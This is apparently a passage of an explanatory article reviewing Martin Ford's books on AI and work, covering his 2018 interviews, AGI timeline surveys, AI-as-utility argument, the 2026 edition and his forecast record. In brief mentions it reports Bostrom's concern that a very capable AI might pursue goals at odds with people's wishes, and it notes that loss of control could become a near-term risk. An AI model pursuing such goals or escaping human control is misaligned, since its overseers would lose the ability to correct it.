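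The company, then based in Kansas City, had raised $4 million by October 2020. Its chief technology officer, Erick Went, told Steinmetz that Americans paid about a penny a gallon for tap water, a price that a machine drawing water from air would struggle to match. Such a machine has a better chance where the taps have stopped working. The company later moved to Florida and, according to its own account in Curtis's *Tampa startup makes water out of thin air*, was helping communities and hospitals during disasters. Ford was still involved in early 2018. A booking agency continued to list him as a board member in 2026, but speaker profiles are often out of date, so he may have left by then.

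## What did the later books add, and how have Ford's views held up by 2026?

In late 2017, Ben Renow-Clarke, an editor at the technical publisher Packt, proposed a book of interviews with the people building AI. It became Ford's third book, *Architects of Intelligence* (2018). Ford interviewed 23 of them between February and August 2018, mostly for an hour or more. He says in the book that his part was mainly to arrange and conduct the conversations. Each person could revise and expand the edited transcript, so the book is a dependable record of what they were willing to put in print, though some may have been blunter in person.

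### Twenty-three conversations

The best known were Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who had kept working on neural networks (software loosely modelled on brain cells) when most researchers had given up on them. Ford also interviewed Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, several robot builders, and some researchers who considered deep learning only one tool among many. Seven of the 23 interviewees worked or had worked for Google or its parent company.

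Ford asked everyone he interviewed about jobs, the path to AGI and the risks of AI. They disagreed most about the path to AGI. Hassabis had great faith in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, with numerical rewards for doing well. David Ferrucci, who had led IBM's Watson team, wanted to combine neural networks with other techniques and thought the practical tools already existed, Ford reports in *When Will Science Achieve AI*, his article about the interviews. Some deep learning researchers thought it silly to engineer common sense into a machine directly. One compared it to sticking bits of information into a brain, Ford told The Verge (2018).

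All of them named skills that AI still lacked, such as applying knowledge from one field to another and learning from data that people hadn't labelled. Within a few years, language models got around much of the second problem by learning to predict the next word in ordinary text, which nobody has to label.

The interviewees also disagreed about how dangerous AI is. Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, considered it a greater threat to human existence than climate change, because a very capable system might pursue a goal that differs from what people want. Barbara Grosz, a Harvard computer scientist, called such scenarios a distraction from the ethical problems of existing systems. Most of the others thought the existential threat was remote compared with economic disruption and automated weapons.

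Ford found only one real point of consensus, that AI would keep advancing quickly and would probably disrupt the job market and society. This supports his case less than it seems to, because AI researchers know what machines may soon be able to do but have no special expertise in the economic question of whether displaced workers will find other jobs. Ford did also interview James Manyika, chairman of the McKinsey Global Institute, who had worked in AI and then studied its effects on workplaces.

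### Eighteen guesses about AGI

Ford asked each person for the year by which AGI would have at least a 50 percent chance of existing. Five declined. The other 18 gave an average of 2099, which was 81 years away, and The Verge put that year in a headline. Fourteen of the 18 guesses were at least 50 years away. Only two people let Ford print their names with their guesses. The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave the earliest year, 2029, and Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot maker iRobot, gave the latest, 2200.

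Ford called the survey very informal, and the answers show why. Eight of the guesses are exactly 50, 100 or 150 years after 2018, so those people evidently picked round numbers. Even if he had drawn 18 names at random from the whole field, the spread of their answers would give the average a 95 percent margin of error of about 26 years either way, and he chose them for their prominence. In so small a group, the five who declined could also have changed the average. It would have been 2086 if they had all said 2040, and 2121 if they had all said 2200.

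Ford suggested to The Verge that younger researchers tended to be more optimistic, because older ones had lived through the field's disappointments. The two named guesses don't fit that pattern, since Kurzweil, who was 70, was more optimistic than Brooks, who was 63.

A bigger sample doesn't solve every problem. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 and took steps to reduce bias. The respondents gave machines an even chance of being able to do every human task by 2047, but every occupation only by 2116. The two dates ought to be close, because an occupation is a bundle of tasks. Ford asked about "human-level AI", which each person could interpret differently.

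Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and textbook author, thought it futile to give a number. He told Ford that on September 11, 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms. Leo Szilard read about it, was annoyed, and thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next morning. The story is a good reason to avoid saying "never", but not to expect a breakthrough soon, because most confident dismissals aren't overturned so quickly.

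### AI as electricity

In *Rule of the Robots*, published in September 2021, Ford argues that AI is becoming a utility. Hachette UK's *Rule of the Robots* (2021) calls it a kind of "electricity of intelligence". In FUTURES Podcast's *Artificial Intelligence Will Transform Everything w/ Martin Ford*, an interview about the book, he compared cloud computing to power lines. A business can rent AI over the internet from Amazon, Google or Microsoft without building the equipment or hiring people with doctorates.

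Ford admits that the comparison with electricity is flawed, according to a review by the IET, a British engineering institution. People generally regard electricity as good, whereas algorithms can also do harm.

Electricity also spread slowly, as Ford himself explained on the ModernCTO Podcast. Steam-powered factories had one central engine that drove all the machines through pulleys. When electricity arrived, owners replaced the engine with one big motor and kept the same layout. They didn't give each machine its own motor, which was far more efficient, until much later. He expected a similar delay before businesses worked out how to use AI.

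Economists who doubt Ford's forecast use the same history. Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* cites the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimated in late 2024 that AI would be ready to take over or heavily assist only about 5 percent of jobs in the next decade. If the change takes several decades, workers and institutions have time to adjust. Other economists object that this argument treats AI as a single shock, when AI keeps improving. Their objection is fair, because electric motors did not become able to do a foreman's job while factories were changing their layouts.

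Most of Ford's optimism in 2021 was about science. His main example was AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins from their genetic sequences. A protein's shape determines what it does, and scientists had been trying to make such predictions for fifty years. AlphaFold could do it well for many proteins. Ford expected it to speed up the search for new drugs, and hoped AI would also help with clean energy, new materials and the next pandemic. He was right about AlphaFold's importance, and Hassabis shared a Nobel Prize for it in 2024. But knowing a protein's shape is an early step in making a drug, and trials in patients still take years.

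Ford told the FUTURES Podcast that the public should worry most about problems that had already appeared or soon would. He listed lost jobs and inequality, autonomous weapons, cyberattacks, biased algorithms and deepfakes, which are convincing fake recordings. He warned that someone could release a deepfake just before an election and make a politician appear to say anything. Bookends' description of the book also lists the power AI gives authoritarian governments to control their people.

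Ford wanted a regulator similar to the US Food and Drug Administration, with authority over particular uses of AI but not over research. He ranked superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, well below the other risks because it might be 50 or 100 years away. The ranking depended on that estimate, and by 2026 he was writing that many leading experts expected AGI within about five years. On that timetable, loss of control is a near-term risk too.

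### The 2026 edition

The revised *Rise of the Robots* appeared on June 2, 2026. In *A new edition of “Rise of the Robots” will be available*, Ford says he updated it extensively to cover generative AI, which produces text, images and code, as well as advances in robotics. The publisher's old description warned paralegals, journalists, office workers and programmers. The new one, from Basic Books, names attorneys instead of paralegals, along with financial analysts and software developers. Both descriptions say that more training and education won't work.

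Robots are less central than the title suggests. In the February 2025 podcast *Futurist Martin Ford on AI, Jobs, and the Future of Work*, Ford said white-collar jobs might disappear before blue-collar ones because a program that does office work can be copied at once to thousands of computers, while somebody has to build and maintain every robot.

In August 2026 the magazine In These Times printed an excerpt titled *AI Is Coming for All of Our Jobs*. Ford opens it with predictions from executives. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within a few years. Jim Farley, chief executive of the Ford Motor Company, soon predicted that it would replace half of all white-collar workers in the United States. The start-up Mechanize wants to automate all work and points out that American workers earn about $18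 trillion a year.

These are expectations and ambitions, and an AI company may benefit when customers believe its product can replace staff. Ford's argument about money is better, though it explains only why AI companies will try to automate jobs, not whether they will succeed. He writes that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent an estimated $410 billion in 2025, far more than AI was earning, and that investors will eventually want a return. The most obvious way to provide one is to sell AI that does the work of paid employees. By the figures in the excerpt, $410 billion is about 2.3 percent of the US wage bill, so AI companies wouldn't need to replace most workers to earn it back.

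Ford was gloomier in a June interview with the Danish newspaper Børsen, which pb.pl published in Polish as *Początek końca kapitalizmu* (2026). He said that in the long run a significant part of society would inevitably be unable to find traditional work, and that this could be the beginning of the end of capitalism. He repeated his earlier argument that firms would lose their customers. But he has long presented a basic income as a way to keep the market economy going, so this was a warning about what happens if governments do nothing.

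He was more cautious about timing. AI won't take most jobs until models can learn on the job, according to the summary of an August interview, *Rise of the Robots: Martin Ford on AI, Jobs and Basic Income*, on the German site FinanzNachrichten. A new employee can remember a correction the next day, but a language model normally stops changing once its developers finish training it, so somebody has to supply the correction again, for example in a file of notes. Good notes help, but much of what an experienced worker knows has never been written down.

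### Forecasts and events

In 2015 Ford thought there might be too few jobs in perhaps 10 or 20 years, which means between 2025 and 2035. The early end of that range has passed without a general shortage of work. In the ModernCTO interview, released on March 16, 2022, according to a podcast directory, he again talked about the next ten to twenty years, which moved the range to between 2032 and 2042. The worst case in his first book, with 75 percent of Americans out of work, was set in 2089, so it can't be tested yet.

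Ford's forecast for self-driving cars has held up better. In early 2018 he expected them to be generally available in 10 to 15 years, or between 2028 and 2033. He wasn't entirely consistent, since he listed "the advent of true self-driving cars" among recent achievements in his article on the 23 interviews, then said in 2021 that they still didn't exist. Waymo, Google's sister company, has since opened driverless taxi services in several American cities, but they can't take passengers everywhere, so Ford's range still looks reasonable.

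He was also right to be sceptical of Elon Musk, who said in 2021 that Tesla would have a prototype humanoid robot in about a year and that such robots would do people's grocery shopping. Ford called the shopping "pure fantasy" but said Tesla might have something to show by then. A year later Tesla showed a robot that could walk and wave. Ford was less perceptive about Tesla's cars. He considered their huge supply of driving data an advantage, but Waymo offered driverless rides first, with a far smaller fleet.

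His worst forecast was about AGI. In the March 2022 podcast, he said it was "probably at a minimum something like fifty years away", which would be 2072 at the earliest. OpenAI released ChatGPT eight months later. The five-year estimate he reported in 2026 is about four decades earlier than his minimum. AGI hasn't arrived, so his forecast could still prove right, but "at a minimum" was far too confident.

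The mistake matters more for his career advice than for his main argument, which never depended on AGI. In 2021 he told people to move into creative work, work based on relationships, or skilled trades such as plumbing, and he cited scientists as creative workers who were relatively safe. In July 2025 AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students whose problems require original proofs. One result doesn't put mathematicians out of work, but originality no longer clearly protects a job from automation. Skilled trades still look fairly safe.

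### Jobs and demand

Automation can hurt workers even when there is no general shortage of jobs. Ford also warns about deskilling, in which software lets a low-paid worker do what used to be a good middle-class job, a change that would not show up in a count of jobs.

His argument about demand has been harder to defend. In 2015 he told National Geographic that economists all over the world were discussing weak consumer demand, citing Europe as an example. In 2022, inflation in the euro area passed 10 percent. Expensive energy and disrupted supplies caused much of it, but businesses could hardly have raised prices so much if their customers had run out of money. Ford could correctly answer that machines hadn't yet replaced enough workers to weaken demand, but then the weak demand of 2015 wasn't good evidence for his theory either.

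Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, called one of Ford's books the best up-to-date guide to AI's social and economic implications, in praise that Bookends prints with *Rule of the Robots*. But he doesn't share Ford's main fear: "AI will not bring mass unemployment," he said in a speech that Fortune (2026) reported in May, "but it will change most jobs." Cowen thinks the psychological and social strain of adjusting may be a harder problem than unemployment. Ford has long worried about that strain too, but he also doubts that there will be enough new jobs.
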